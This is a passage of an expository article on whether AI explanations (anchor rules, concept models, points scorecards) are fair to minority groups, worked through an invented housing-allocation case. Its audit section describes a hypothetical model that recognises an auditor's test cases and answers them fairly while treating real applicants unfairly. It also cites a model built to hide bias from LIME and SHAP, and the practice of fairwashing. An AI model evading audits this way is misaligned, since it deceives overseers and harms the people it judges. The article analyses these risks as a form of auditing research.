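# Rules, concepts and scoring models as fair explanations, and how culturally specific concepts can make them unfair

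## Three kinds of explanation and what it means for one to be fair

An explanation of an automated decision tells a human reader why a computer model gave a particular person a particular result. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use models that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Many combine so many quantities in so many ways that nobody can follow a prediction from beginning to end, and a research field called explainable AI tries to make their predictions understandable. Some laws now require explanations. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation of the role of the AI system" when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision about them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that it covers fields including credit scoring, education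 and employment.

A neighboring field, algorithmic fairness, studies whether models treat men and women, ethnic groups or age groups equitably. Most of its work concerns outcome fairness, or who receives which decision. Whether the explanations are fair is a newer question. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications related to it and credits three kinds of explanation with a structural advantage: if-then rules, concepts with human names, and models simple enough to read directly. It warns that all three can become unfair when they encode cultural knowledge that members of minority groups do not have.

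### One application, explained three ways

In an invented case, a city has forty places in supported housing, flats where staff help tenants with medication, money and cooking. Several hundred people apply. A caseworker interviews each applicant and writes notes. A model ranks the applications using these notes, along with records of hospital stays and past tenancies, and the city offers places from the top of the list. One applicant, who lives with relatives and struggles to wash, cook and pay bills, ranks too low to get a place and asks why. The explanation the city can give depends on which system it bought.

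Suppose it bought a large neural network that nobody can read. A separate program then probes the network with altered versions of the application and looks for a short rule under which the result almost never changes. It returns: if the applicant lives with relatives and has had no hospital stay in the past year, then low priority. Researchers call such a rule an anchor, and two numbers describe it. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction as this applicant. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. In symbols, a rule A is an anchor for the case x under the model f when

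P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) ) ≥ τ

where z is another case, A(z) means that z satisfies the rule, and τ is a threshold such as 0.95.

Suppose instead that the city bought a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have named in advance and then decides from those concepts alone. For this applicant, it gives "cannot manage daily tasks" a value of 0.9 and "socially isolated" a value of 0.1, and the low value for isolation weakens the application.

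The city could instead use a scoring model, which adds a few small whole-number points and compares the total with a cutoff. The score sheet gives four points for "cannot manage daily tasks", three for "socially isolated", two for a hospital stay in the past year and two for an eviction in the past two years. This year's cutoff is six. The applicant has four points. If "socially isolated" were also ticked, the total would be seven and the applicant would get a flat.

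Each of the three systems is easier to follow than the last. An anchor is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it by probing an existing model without changing it. It can therefore be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In a concept bottleneck model, the reader can follow everything from the concepts onward, but not how a page of interview notes became 0.1 for "socially isolated". That number may also carry information unrelated to isolation, a problem called concept leakage. The scoring model is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own calculation is the explanation. Anyone who can add can check it from the ticks to the total. But the arithmetic can't show whether a caseworker was right to decide that a person who lives with relatives is not isolated, because that decision is made before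 the calculation starts.

### Four meanings of "fair explanation"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different properties, and an explanation can have any one of them while lacking another.

Equal faithfulness is the easiest to measure. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call an explanation model fair if it is highly and equally faithful for all protected groups. They trained simple models to imitate complex ones on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and counted how often the imitation agreed with the original in each group. The gaps between groups reached 7 percent, and for disadvantaged groups faithfulness fell as much as 21 percent below the average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) explains how unequal faithfulness could hurt someone. In its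 hypothetical hospital, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on irrelevant details such as zip code. The explanations for male patients show this, so doctors override the model. The explanations for female patients list fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

Popoola and Sheppard also say that a 2020 paper by Begley and colleagues found less faithful explanations for minority patients. But Dai and colleagues describe that paper as a method for tracing a model's unfairness to its inputs, so the measurements by Balagopalan and colleagues are safer evidence.

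Explanation invariance concerns the content of what people receive. Popoola and Sheppard define it as a condition on probabilities. Write E(X) for the explanation a person gets, A for the person's protected group, and X_rel for the features relevant to the task, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies (features that stand in for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity). An explanation method is fair when, for every set S of possible explanations, every value x of the relevant features and every pair of groups a and b,

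P( E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a ) = P( E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b )

Among people who are alike in every respect that matters to the decision, the distribution of explanations should be the same in each group. A method can violate this condition even if it always returns the same explanation for the same file, because people with the same relevant features can still differ in other entries, and those entries may correlate with group membership.

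Most of the difficulty is in deciding what belongs in X_rel. If "lives with relatives" is relevant to a housing decision, applicants who live with relatives form a separate class and the rule may cite the fact freely, but if it is a proxy for ethnicity, the same rule may violate the condition. The formula doesn't specify which is true, so someone has to decide beforehand, and that decision will often determine whether the rule counts as fair.

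Popoola and Sheppard illustrate a violation with two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model's explanation weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, imagines two job rejections in which a candidate with a white man's name learns which experience was missing and an equally qualified candidate with a Black woman's name gets one curt sentence. It is hard to tell from Veldanda's experiments how common such pairs are, because they record the absolute difference between two explanations, which is never negative, and then test whether the typical difference is above zero. Almost any two different texts will pass that test, including two letters to candidates of the same group.

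The experiments of Van den Bulck and colleagues are more informative, and they show that faithfulness and invariance can each hold without the other. The researchers took people whom a model had turned down and computed SHAP values, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs according to how far each one pushed it up or down. They then had five language models turn the values into letters. In data on employees in Saudi Arabia, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favor, but the small model gpt-4o-mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. The error had nothing to do with the reader's group as such. When the researchers relabeled young employees as older ones, the share of letters that gave the correct direction for the most important factor barely changed, from 34 to 32 percent. But young employees and women more often had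 one to five years of experience, so faithfulness was badly unequal even though people with the same record got the same treatment. The letters got the direction of the most important factor right for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

The larger model claude-sonnet-4-6 showed no significant faithfulness gap between groups in any of the four datasets. But in letters to rejected law school applicants, it told 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white ones that race and gender had played no role. Changing only the race label on the non-white applicants' files reduced their share to 10 percent. The statement was true, but it took up space in a letter of at most 250 words, and letters containing it mentioned fewer than half as many of the secondary factors in the application. The letters therefore failed on invariance even though there was no significant gap in faithfulness.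 This result distinguishes the two ideas, but it isn't yet evidence about rules, concepts or points, because the letters explained SHAP values and were scored against those values rather than the underlying model.

An explanation can also be fair in the sense that acting on it takes equal effort for each group. Researchers call the steps that would reverse a refusal "recourse". *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which a bank issues credit cards to everyone whose income is above a cutoff. Two groups have the same average income, exactly at the cutoff, but incomes in one group are twice as spread out. Half of each group gets a card, and the bank's prediction is perfect for both, so the usual tests of outcome fairness detect no problem. If incomes follow a bell curve, refused applicants are on average √(2/π),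 or about 0.80, standard deviations below the cutoff. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, they need an average of 0.80 more units of income in the narrow group and 1.60 in the wide group. A letter saying "earn more" would be equally true for everyone refused, but following it would take twice as large an increase in income, on average, in the wide group.

Two groups can also face equal costs and still be treated unfairly. Suppose refused applicants in each group face an average cost of 10, but the model refuses 20 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. Averaged over everyone in each group, the costs are 2 and 6. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues for this second measure, which counts accepted people as zero. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) lists other measures, including one that counts only the extra cost of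 making the advice realistic and one under which advice should steer people toward successful members of their own group. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether the same system is fair because they used different measures.

All these measures fit loans better than housing, because nobody should have to become more isolated to get a flat. A refused housing applicant can usefully get the record corrected, with a doctor's letter or a second interview, so we should compare how hard it is for different groups to get that correction.

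The remaining meaning is epistemic accessibility, the equal ability of different groups to understand, contest and act on an explanation. Suppose the city sends everyone the same kind of points sheet, fully accurate, and offers a second interview for free. To a caseworker, "daily tasks" means a known list: washing, dressing, cooking, shopping and managing money. Applicants who have dealt with social services before know the list and notice when an item is missing from their notes. Other applicants read the words in their everyday sense and don't notice the omission. The sheet is equally faithful to everyone, people with the same file get the same sheet, and correcting it costs everyone the same, yet only the applicants who know the list can use it. The hospital in Dai and colleagues' example has the opposite problem, because the doctors understand the explanations for women but those explanations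 are false.

Popoola and Sheppard describe several ways that access to an explanation can differ even when its content is the same. A letter may frame a refusal as a deficiency or as a target to reach, and readers react differently. People with less schooling may get less from an equally complex text. People who expect institutions to ignore them may not bother to object. Popoola and Sheppard distinguish these differences from what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, for instance when others find them less credible because of who they are. Epistemic accessibility concerns who can use an explanation once it exists.

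### The five axioms

Popoola and Sheppard turn these ideas into five axioms, which they regard as minimum requirements in high-stakes settings:

- Process consistency: similar people in different groups get similar explanations.
- Counterfactual stability: a person's explanation stays about the same if only the protected attribute changes.
- Distributional parity: across whole groups, the overall spread of explanations is about the same.
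- Actionability symmetry: the average cost of getting from refusal to approval is about the same in each group.
- Epistemic accessibility: the ability to comprehend, contest and act on an explanation is equitable across groups.

By their account existing metrics can approximate every requirement except epistemic accessibility, which no metric captures.

None of the axioms directly requires an explanation to be true. A city could send every applicant the sentence "We assessed your application against our criteria" and satisfy process consistency, counterfactual stability and distributional parity without explaining anything. Faithfulness enters only as a possible quality score in one of the metrics recommended for distributional parity. Distributional parity also compares whole groups without holding relevant features fixed. If older applicants really do have more trouble with daily tasks,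 faithful explanations will mention daily tasks more often for them, which violates distributional parity but not the invariance formula. Invariance therefore looks like the better standard for explanations meant to be faithful.

Fairness of explanations is separate from fairness of outcomes. In the loan illustration, both applicants get the money and only the explanations are unequal. Explanations can also be equally faithful when outcomes are unequal. For example, Austria's public employment service designed a model to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work and to give support only to those in the middle band. According to *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the model explicitly counted being a woman, having care responsibilities and lacking European citizenship as negative factors. A letter listing those weights could have been faithful for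 every recipient, but it would not have changed who got support.

Making outcomes fairer does not reliably make explanations fairer either. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) applied three standard techniques for making outcomes fairer to models trained on five datasets, most of them about credit, and then compared how far refused people in each group were from approval. Resampling the training cases near the decision boundary tended to make both outcomes and distances from approval fairer, but reweighting the training data widened the gap in distance between groups. For the same models, advice that copied the nearest successful applicant burdened disadvantaged groups more than advice from a broader search. The samples included at most 50 refused people per group, and only 14 in one case, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its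 size.

### Fair explanations and explanations that expose unfairness

Much of the literature that mentions explanation and fairness together is about using explanations to find out whether a model discriminates, rather than whether the explanations themselves are fair. Dai and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation accurately portrays the model's fairness and whether the explanation method works equally well for every group.

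The two are connected, and Balagopalan and colleagues prove how. Suppose an auditor studies a simple stand-in model E because the real model B is unreadable. For each person, let the error be E's prediction minus B's. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

gap(E) − gap(B) = (average error in group 1) − (average error in group 0)

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favorable predictions. If the city's model offers flats to 30 percent of both groups, and the stand-in is right on average for one group but 10 points too low for the other, the auditor sees a 10-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction would hide a real one. High faithfulness on average is no protection, since what enters the equation is the difference between the groups.

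A system can also be built to hide its unfairness. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post hoc method working only from a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model is fair. They imagine a system that recognizes an auditor's test cases and answers those as a fair model would, while treating real applicants differently. The auditor would then get the same explanations as for a fair model. Anchors have this weakness because the program that finds them uses only inputs and outputs. A published points sheet avoids the problem, provided the city actually uses it.

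In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined 175 articles and sorted their claims about how explanations promote fairness into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help achieve fairness, without specifying what kind. The others are that explanations help people report unfairness in a model, trace its sources, reduce it, judge whether a model is fair, feel more fairly treated, and build their own ideas of fairness into a system. Deck and colleagues found that many of the claims were vague, didn't argue why the kind of fairness in question matters, or were out of step with what the methods can do. A common example of the last problem is treating a low weight on gender as proof of equal outcomes, which can still differ because other inputs can carry the same information and because groups can differ in how often they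 meet the legitimate criteria. They also report that people may rate a process as fairer simply because it came with an explanation, even a misleading one.

Fahimi and colleagues caution that when an explanation exposes a disparity, the problem may lie in the data or in the world the data describe. If caseworkers record applicants from one community as "not isolated" because they misread large households, the data are wrong and the city can fix its system. If the data correctly show that one community suffers more evictions, the disparity comes from the housing market, and changing the model will not cure it. They concede that the line between the two is not always sharp. In the housing case, someone would have to visit the household to know which it is.

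### The central claim, taken apart

Deck and colleagues ask anyone who links explanation to fairness to specify which method, which kind of fairness, by what route and for whom. Popoola and Sheppard's claim about rules, concepts and readable models does better on this test than most. The methods are named, the kind of fairness is epistemic accessibility, and the people concerned are members of minority groups. The route is where it gets thin. Written out, the claim has three premises:

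1. Rules, concepts and readable models give explanations that are "closer to natural language and human reasoning" than other explanations are.
2. An explanation that is closer to human reasoning gives all groups better access.
3. When the rules, concepts or scores encode culturally specific knowledge, some groups lose that access.

The premise about closeness to human reasoning seems plausible. "Lives with relatives, no hospital stay" reads more like a reason than a SHAP value of +0.135 does. But closeness is a matter of degree, and a points sheet with four items is closer than one with forty.

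The step from closeness to access is harder to justify, because "better access" can mean that more people understand an explanation or that the gap in understanding between groups is smaller. If 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another understand a chart of SHAP values, while 90 and 60 percent understand a points sheet, the sheet helps both groups but triples the gap between them. A city might reasonably choose the sheet anyway, but Popoola and Sheppard define epistemic accessibility as equality between groups, so only evidence of a narrower gap would support their claim as stated. As evidence of better access, they cite papers that introduced or championed the methods, not comparisons of how different groups understand them. As evidence that people differ in how they understand rules, they cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which they describe inconsistently, as a study of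 rule-based explanations in one passage and of SHAP charts in another.

Their ratings of families of methods against the five axioms leave the status of anchors unclear. Concept bottleneck models and scorecards get a "yes" on every axiom except epistemic accessibility, where they get a "partial". Post hoc methods get a "no" on that axiom. The examples given of post hoc methods are SHAP and a similar method called LIME, but anchors are post hoc too. Either anchors are an exception missing from the ratings, or readable wording alone does not give a method the advantage.

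The premise about culture is only that access can be lost, so a single real case would establish it. It is more useful to ask how often this happens and how much it matters, and to ask this separately for two problems that the premise's wording doesn't distinguish. An applicant may not know what "socially isolated" means on an official form. Or the applicant may know what it means and be isolated, but the caseworker sees a house full of people and leaves the box unticked. A glossary would help with the first problem but not the second, which is a measurement error and would remain even if every applicant understood the form perfectly.

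## Anchor rules: how they are found and whom they fit

Of the three kinds of explanation, only an anchor has to be searched for. A points sheet and the concepts in a concept bottleneck model come with the model, but a program has to test many possible rules to find one such as "lives with relatives, no hospital stay in the past year". The program's designer decides which altered cases to try, how much disagreement to tolerate and which rule to keep when several would do. These decisions affect how well the rule fits the person who receives it.

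### How the search works

The standard version of the method comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). The program starts with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and a list of candidate conditions, each true of the case it is explaining. For the housing applicant, these include "lives with relatives", "no hospital stay in the past year" and "no eviction in the past two years". The program adds conditions one at a time and tests each resulting rule.

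To test a rule, it makes altered copies of the application. It keeps the facts that the rule mentions, replaces the others, and runs the model on each copy. When the data form a table, the replacements come from another person: the program picks a random row from a stored dataset and overwrites only the columns that the rule mentions. The share of copies that get the same prediction as the original is an estimate of the rule's precision, prec(A). Because a sample can mislead, the program accepts a rule only when its true precision very probably reaches the threshold τ:

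P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Among the rules that pass, the program looks for the one with the greatest coverage, cov(A) = P(A(z)), where z ranges over copies with nothing held fixed.

Running the model thousands of times is slow, so the program concentrates its samples on the most promising rules. It uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each rule is a machine, each altered copy is a play, and a play wins if the prediction stays the same. At every step, the program picks the rule with the highest estimated precision and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound on its precision. It draws one more copy for each and updates both estimates. A rule that wins only three of its first ten plays therefore gets few more. The program stops when the first rule's lower bound comes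 within a small tolerance of the second's upper bound.

The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. If a share p of n copies agreed, the program still considers every true precision q for which

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β

where β is larger when the program has to be more certain. The algorithm adjusts β as it goes, but a fixed value of 3, roughly ln(1/0.05), shows the scale. If 97 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.91, and the rule can't yet pass a threshold of 0.95. At the same rate of agreement it would pass after about 610 copies.

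In the housing case, "lives with relatives" might have a precision of 0.84 by itself and 0.97 when combined with "no hospital stay", but each added condition can only reduce coverage. The program keeps the ten best rules at every stage, a technique called beam search, because if it kept only one, it could not undo a poor early choice. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the researchers' first version, which kept only one rule at each stage and looked for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.

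An anchor gives facts that were enough for the prediction, but they may not have been necessary. If the applicant proves that the entry "lives with relatives" is wrong, the rule no longer applies, but the model may still assign low priority for some other reason.

Ribeiro and colleagues also used anchors to examine a model's predictions about people released from prison. One rule predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offenses whose crime was not against property. The researchers concluded from such rules that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

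### The 2018 user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students predicted what a model would do with cases they hadn't seen, and could answer "I don't know". Two of the models predicted income and reoffending. For each of these, the students saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two, and answered ten new questions after each round. Each student saw anchors for one of the two models and, for the other, explanations from LIME, which gives each input a positive or negative weight. The students also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two photographs.

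The table gives two percentages for each condition: how often the students were right when they answered, and how often they answered at all.

| | Income | Reoffending | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |

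Anchors mostly helped by showing students when not to answer. After one explanation, students with an anchor were right about 43 percent of all the income cases and wrong about none, while students with LIME were right about 61 percent and wrong about 28 percent. An anchor is clearly better for someone for whom a mistake would be serious. But on the reoffending cases, LIME was just as accurate after one explanation, and students using it answered more than twice as often. After two explanations, accuracy with LIME fell to 72.9 percent on reoffending, compared with 95.8 percent for anchors, but on income LIME was slightly more accurate, at 89.9 percent compared with 87.4 percent.

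Students answered faster with anchors than with LIME in every condition. Those given one explanation took 4 to 14 seconds per answer with anchors and 9 to 29 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. The study is good evidence that technically trained readers can apply such rules, but it included no lay readers, and Ribeiro and colleagues gave no results by group.

### Later analysis and faster searches

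The public software doesn't necessarily follow the method in the original paper. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, examined the version for text and found that by default it looks for the shortest rule, not the one with the greatest coverage. It also replaces words with a meaningless placeholder, where the original paper used similar words. For simple models that add up a weight for each word, they proved an approximate result: as one would hope, the rule collects the words that push hardest toward the prediction, strongest first, until it is precise enough.

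They also found that when a prediction is easy, several rules can pass, and the software picks one at random. Two applicants with identical files could therefore receive different rules. This is compatible with explanation invariance as long as the random choice works the same way for every group, but it would confuse applicants who compared their letters.

Speed has been a bigger obstacle to using anchors. In the experiments in *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), the original method took an average of 513 seconds to explain one prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's own method, first released in 2025, reduced this to 59 seconds. It stores a rough rule from each case. When a similar case arrives, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest match in the new case, then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. For the other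 models in the main experiments, it was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the original.

The rules for Llama became somewhat worse, with average length rising from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions and coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored cases that were not similar enough to the new case. If so, people with unusual records may get longer rules more often, but the researchers did not compare groups. They also ran both methods with δ = 0.6, which by the formula above requires only 40 percent confidence that a rule reaches the threshold.

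### How a rule can pass and still fail a minority

Suppose a rule covers 1,000 people. For 900 of them, who belong to a majority group, the model's prediction agrees with the rule 98 percent of the time. For the other 100, who belong to a minority, it agrees 70 percent of the time. The overall precision is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.952

and the rule passes a threshold of 95 percent. A minority applicant who receives it learns that living with relatives and having no recent hospital stay settled the matter. But the model gave a different result to 30 of the 100 minority applicants with exactly those facts. Something else in the file mattered for this applicant, and the letter doesn't mention it.

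The gap can be far larger. If a minority makes up a share w of the people whom a rule covers, and the rule has precision p for everyone else, it passes whenever its precision for the minority is at least

( τ − (1 − w) p ) / w

With p = 1 and w = 0.1, the minority's precision can be as low as 50 percent. If the minority makes up 5 percent or less, its precision can be zero. Drawing more samples does not help, because it only reduces the uncertainty about the average.

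The obvious remedy is to require 95 percent precision in each group, but this could make the rules longer, so that they cover fewer people. A related technique, conformal prediction, has a similar drawback. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that this guarantee holds on average but can fail for a particular group, and that calibrating the method separately for each group fixes this. However, a group that the average guarantee underserved then gets larger sets, which are less useful. To test an anchor rule in each group, the city would also need to know which group each applicant belongs to and have enough records from each. If a tenth of the copies come from the minority, the test would need about 6,100 copies instead of the 610 in the earlier calculation.

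### Altered copies, bins and unusual cases

The 95.2 percent in the example describes real people, but the program measures precision on altered copies, and the two can differ. Because it pastes the rule's facts onto rows from the whole dataset, the copies have the group make-up of the whole dataset, not that of the people who really satisfy the rule. Say the minority makes up 10 percent of all applicants but 40 percent of those who live with relatives and have had no hospital stay. If precision is again 98 percent for the majority and 70 for the minority, the program measures 95.2 percent and accepts the rule. Among the real people whom it covers, the figure is

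0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.868

If a rule relies on something common in a minority and rare elsewhere, such as living in a large household, and fits that minority poorly, it will look more precise than it is. Pasting also produces unrealistic combinations of traits. A copy may combine "lives with relatives" with the eviction record and care needs of someone who has lived alone for twenty years, and the model's output for that copy may tell us little about real people.

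Ribeiro and colleagues checked their anchors on real records that the search had not used. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 percent and fell below 95 in only two. So pasting did little harm on average, but the problem could still affect a minority.

Numbers such as age or income have to be divided into ranges before a rule can use them. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that this loses information and creates arbitrary thresholds. It can lose more information about some communities than others. If the ranges for household size are "one", "two or three" and "four or more", a family of four falls in the same range as a family of nine. In a community where most households have between four and nine members, the program can't tell those households apart by size. If the model treats them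 differently, a rule using that range will be imprecise for that community, and no other condition on household size can make it more precise.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the search always ends, because a rule that matches the case exactly is always a valid anchor. Ranges also weaken this guarantee, because even the longest possible rule may then cover people whom the model treats differently. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method can fail to find a suitable rule when the precision requirement is too strict.

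Unusual cases tend to get long rules that cover few people. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married man of about thirty to whom a model gave a 0.57 probability of having a high income, just over the dividing line. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his race, sex, country, age range and occupation, and so repeated most of his record. The researchers expect such rules for predictions near a model's dividing line and for very rare results. In their tests, the average anchor covered between 1.1 and 28.6 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and model.

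In supported housing, applicants just below the cutoff would be the most likely to get a rule too specific to be useful. This is unfortunate because they have the most to gain from contesting a decision. Whether people from minority groups are more often just below the cutoff depends on the city's data.

Nobody appears to have published anchor precision or coverage broken down by group. The income data that Ribeiro and colleagues used record race and sex, so a researcher could easily compute anchors for held-out cases and count, for each group, how often real people who satisfy a rule get the predicted result. Until someone does this, the 95.2 percent example shows only that a failure is possible, and the best evidence on how likely it is comes from other post hoc methods.

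### Group gaps measured in other methods

Balagopalan and colleagues found the largest differences when they used LIME to explain neural networks. The 21 percent shortfall mentioned earlier was for the racial group with the worst explanations in the bar exam data. In the income data, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points, well above the 7 percent in their summary. This gap was measured as simple agreement between explanation and model. In the reoffending data, LIME's largest shortfall for any group was 0.9 points. Simple models that imitated an entire complex model had shortfalls between 0 and 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

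SHAP showed no gap between groups when it used every input, because its values then add up to the model's own prediction. When the researchers restricted SHAP and LIME to fewer inputs, the gaps grew. An anchor with two conditions also uses very few inputs, which gives some reason to expect its precision to differ between groups. The comparison is imperfect because a rule makes a different kind of statement from a list of weights.

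Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the gaps. Retraining the explanation with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps in three datasets and had no effect in the fourth. Making the underlying model fairer reduced one gap in the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8, but that model predicted a pass for more than 99 percent of students, so there was little left to explain. In intensive-care data, gaps in simple agreement shrank to between 0 and 0.6 points when the researchers used only inputs that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex. They conclude that both the data and the explanation method contribute to the gaps.

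Dai and colleagues compared six methods across three datasets and several measures of quality. They found a significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 tests, where chance alone would produce about eight. Eleven of the 30 concerned how many inputs an explanation mentioned, a difference they do not regard as unfair in itself. Of the 54 tests of faithfulness, 13 were significant. Each test compared only five averages per group, so many of the nonsignificant tests could have missed a real gap.

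More recently, researchers have extended these findings to text and looked for causes. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods to five language models, partly using pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Every method could show significant differences between male and female sentences on every measure, even when the training data were balanced, so they attribute the differences mostly to the explanation methods. However, their cleanest test asked the models to identify gender, so the word that changed was itself the answer, which makes the task quite different from a decision about a person.

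In simulations, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found that gaps between groups in the faithfulness of LIME's explanations grew when the disadvantaged people in the training data had little in common with those the model was later used on. In real income data, the gaps were larger when the model did not receive the sensitive attribute. Removing race or sex from a model therefore doesn't guarantee equally faithful explanations. An anchor that worked badly for people in large households would also create a gap, because large households are more common in some groups. The letters that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied created a gap in the same way.

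How much harm such gaps do is less clear. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer relying on explanations of unequal quality and estimated more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. They based the officer's behavior on studies of a different task, so the figure is only illustrative.

### Can an outsider certify that a model reasons fairly?

Popoola and Sheppard claim that no method working only from a model's inputs and outputs can certify fairness. They support this with a proof sketch based on a hypothetical disguised model that behaves fairly on an auditor's test cases but unfairly on real applicants.

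The construction works only if the two sets of cases don't overlap. A model whose only input is the file must give the same file the same answer, whoever submits it. If an auditor resubmits the files of real applicants, the disguised model has to repeat the decisions it gave those applicants. The proof sketch assumes there is no such overlap, so it doesn't cover every possible audit.

The assumption is realistic for anchors because the altered copies mix facts from different people, and a model could learn to recognize the mixtures. Dai and colleagues report that researchers have already built a model that hides openly unfair behavior from LIME and SHAP, which also rely on altered copies.

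The sketch also has a problem with definitions, because Popoola and Sheppard's invariance condition applies to the explanations, not to the model itself. If the disguised model gets exactly the same explanations as a fair model for every applicant, it satisfies that condition and counts as fair. The argument works if we add a separate standard for calling the model's own reasoning or decisions unfair, but the proposition as written doesn't supply one.

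They also state the conclusion too broadly when they apply it to post hoc methods in general. The proof doesn't cover post hoc methods that use a model's internal calculations, including several that Dai and colleagues tested.

I think a stronger version of the argument needs no disguise at first.

Suppose that nearly everyone from one ethnic minority in the city lives with relatives, and hardly anyone else does. A model that penalizes living with relatives and one that penalizes ethnicity would then give almost all real applicants the same results, so an auditor can't tell the models apart using real files. The auditor has to invent files, such as one for a minority applicant who lives alone. But a model built to deceive auditors could learn to recognize invented files and treat them differently, so its results on them are less trustworthy than its results on real files.

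An auditor can still calculate a rule's precision among the real applicants in the city's records. If 212 of them satisfied the rule and 206 of those got low priority, its precision among those people is 97 percent, regardless of what the model does with altered copies. The auditor can calculate the same figure for each group, but can't tell from it why the model reached those results.

### Rules that make an unfair model look fair

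Sometimes the explanation itself misleads people about whether a model is fair. Dai and colleagues describe two studies of this. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues showed that people can deliberately construct rule-based explanations to justify an unfair model's decisions, a practice they called fairwashing. In 2020 Lakkaraju and Bastani studied whether misleading explanations could persuade experts to deploy racially biased models. They showed that explanations that misstate the importance of attributes such as race can convince people that an unfair model is fair.

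This can happen with anchors even when every rule is true. Suppose the housing model gives low priority to 96 percent of applicants who live with relatives and have had no hospital stay, and to 99 percent of applicants from one ethnic minority who have had no hospital stay. Both rules pass the threshold, and both apply to a minority applicant who lives with relatives and has had no hospital stay. If a vendor left ethnicity off the list of candidate conditions, the program would return only the rule about relatives. Checking that rule's precision would not expose the omission, because the rule is 96 percent precise.

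An auditor could run the search again with ethnicity on the list, which works if the model takes ethnicity as an input. If ethnicity affects the model's decisions only through other facts, such as postcode or household size, changing the ethnicity in a copy of a case won't change the model's decision, and the auditor has to compare the real decisions for each group instead.

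## Concept-based models: where the concepts come from and what they hide

An anchor can include only facts that the model receives as inputs, such as "lives with relatives". People who discuss a housing application use broader terms, such as "isolated" or "can't cope", that may appear nowhere in the file. Concept-based methods connect a model's numbers to terms like these. An analyst can look for a concept inside an existing network, or a builder can design a model that must use concepts to decide. Either way, someone has to choose the concepts and supply examples of them. Popoola and Sheppard warn that this choice encodes "cultural and social assumptions" that may disadvantage some groups, but they cite no test of this.

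### Looking for a concept in a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a post hoc method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether a network that labels photographs relies on stripes to recognize zebras, an analyst first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. Each layer of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

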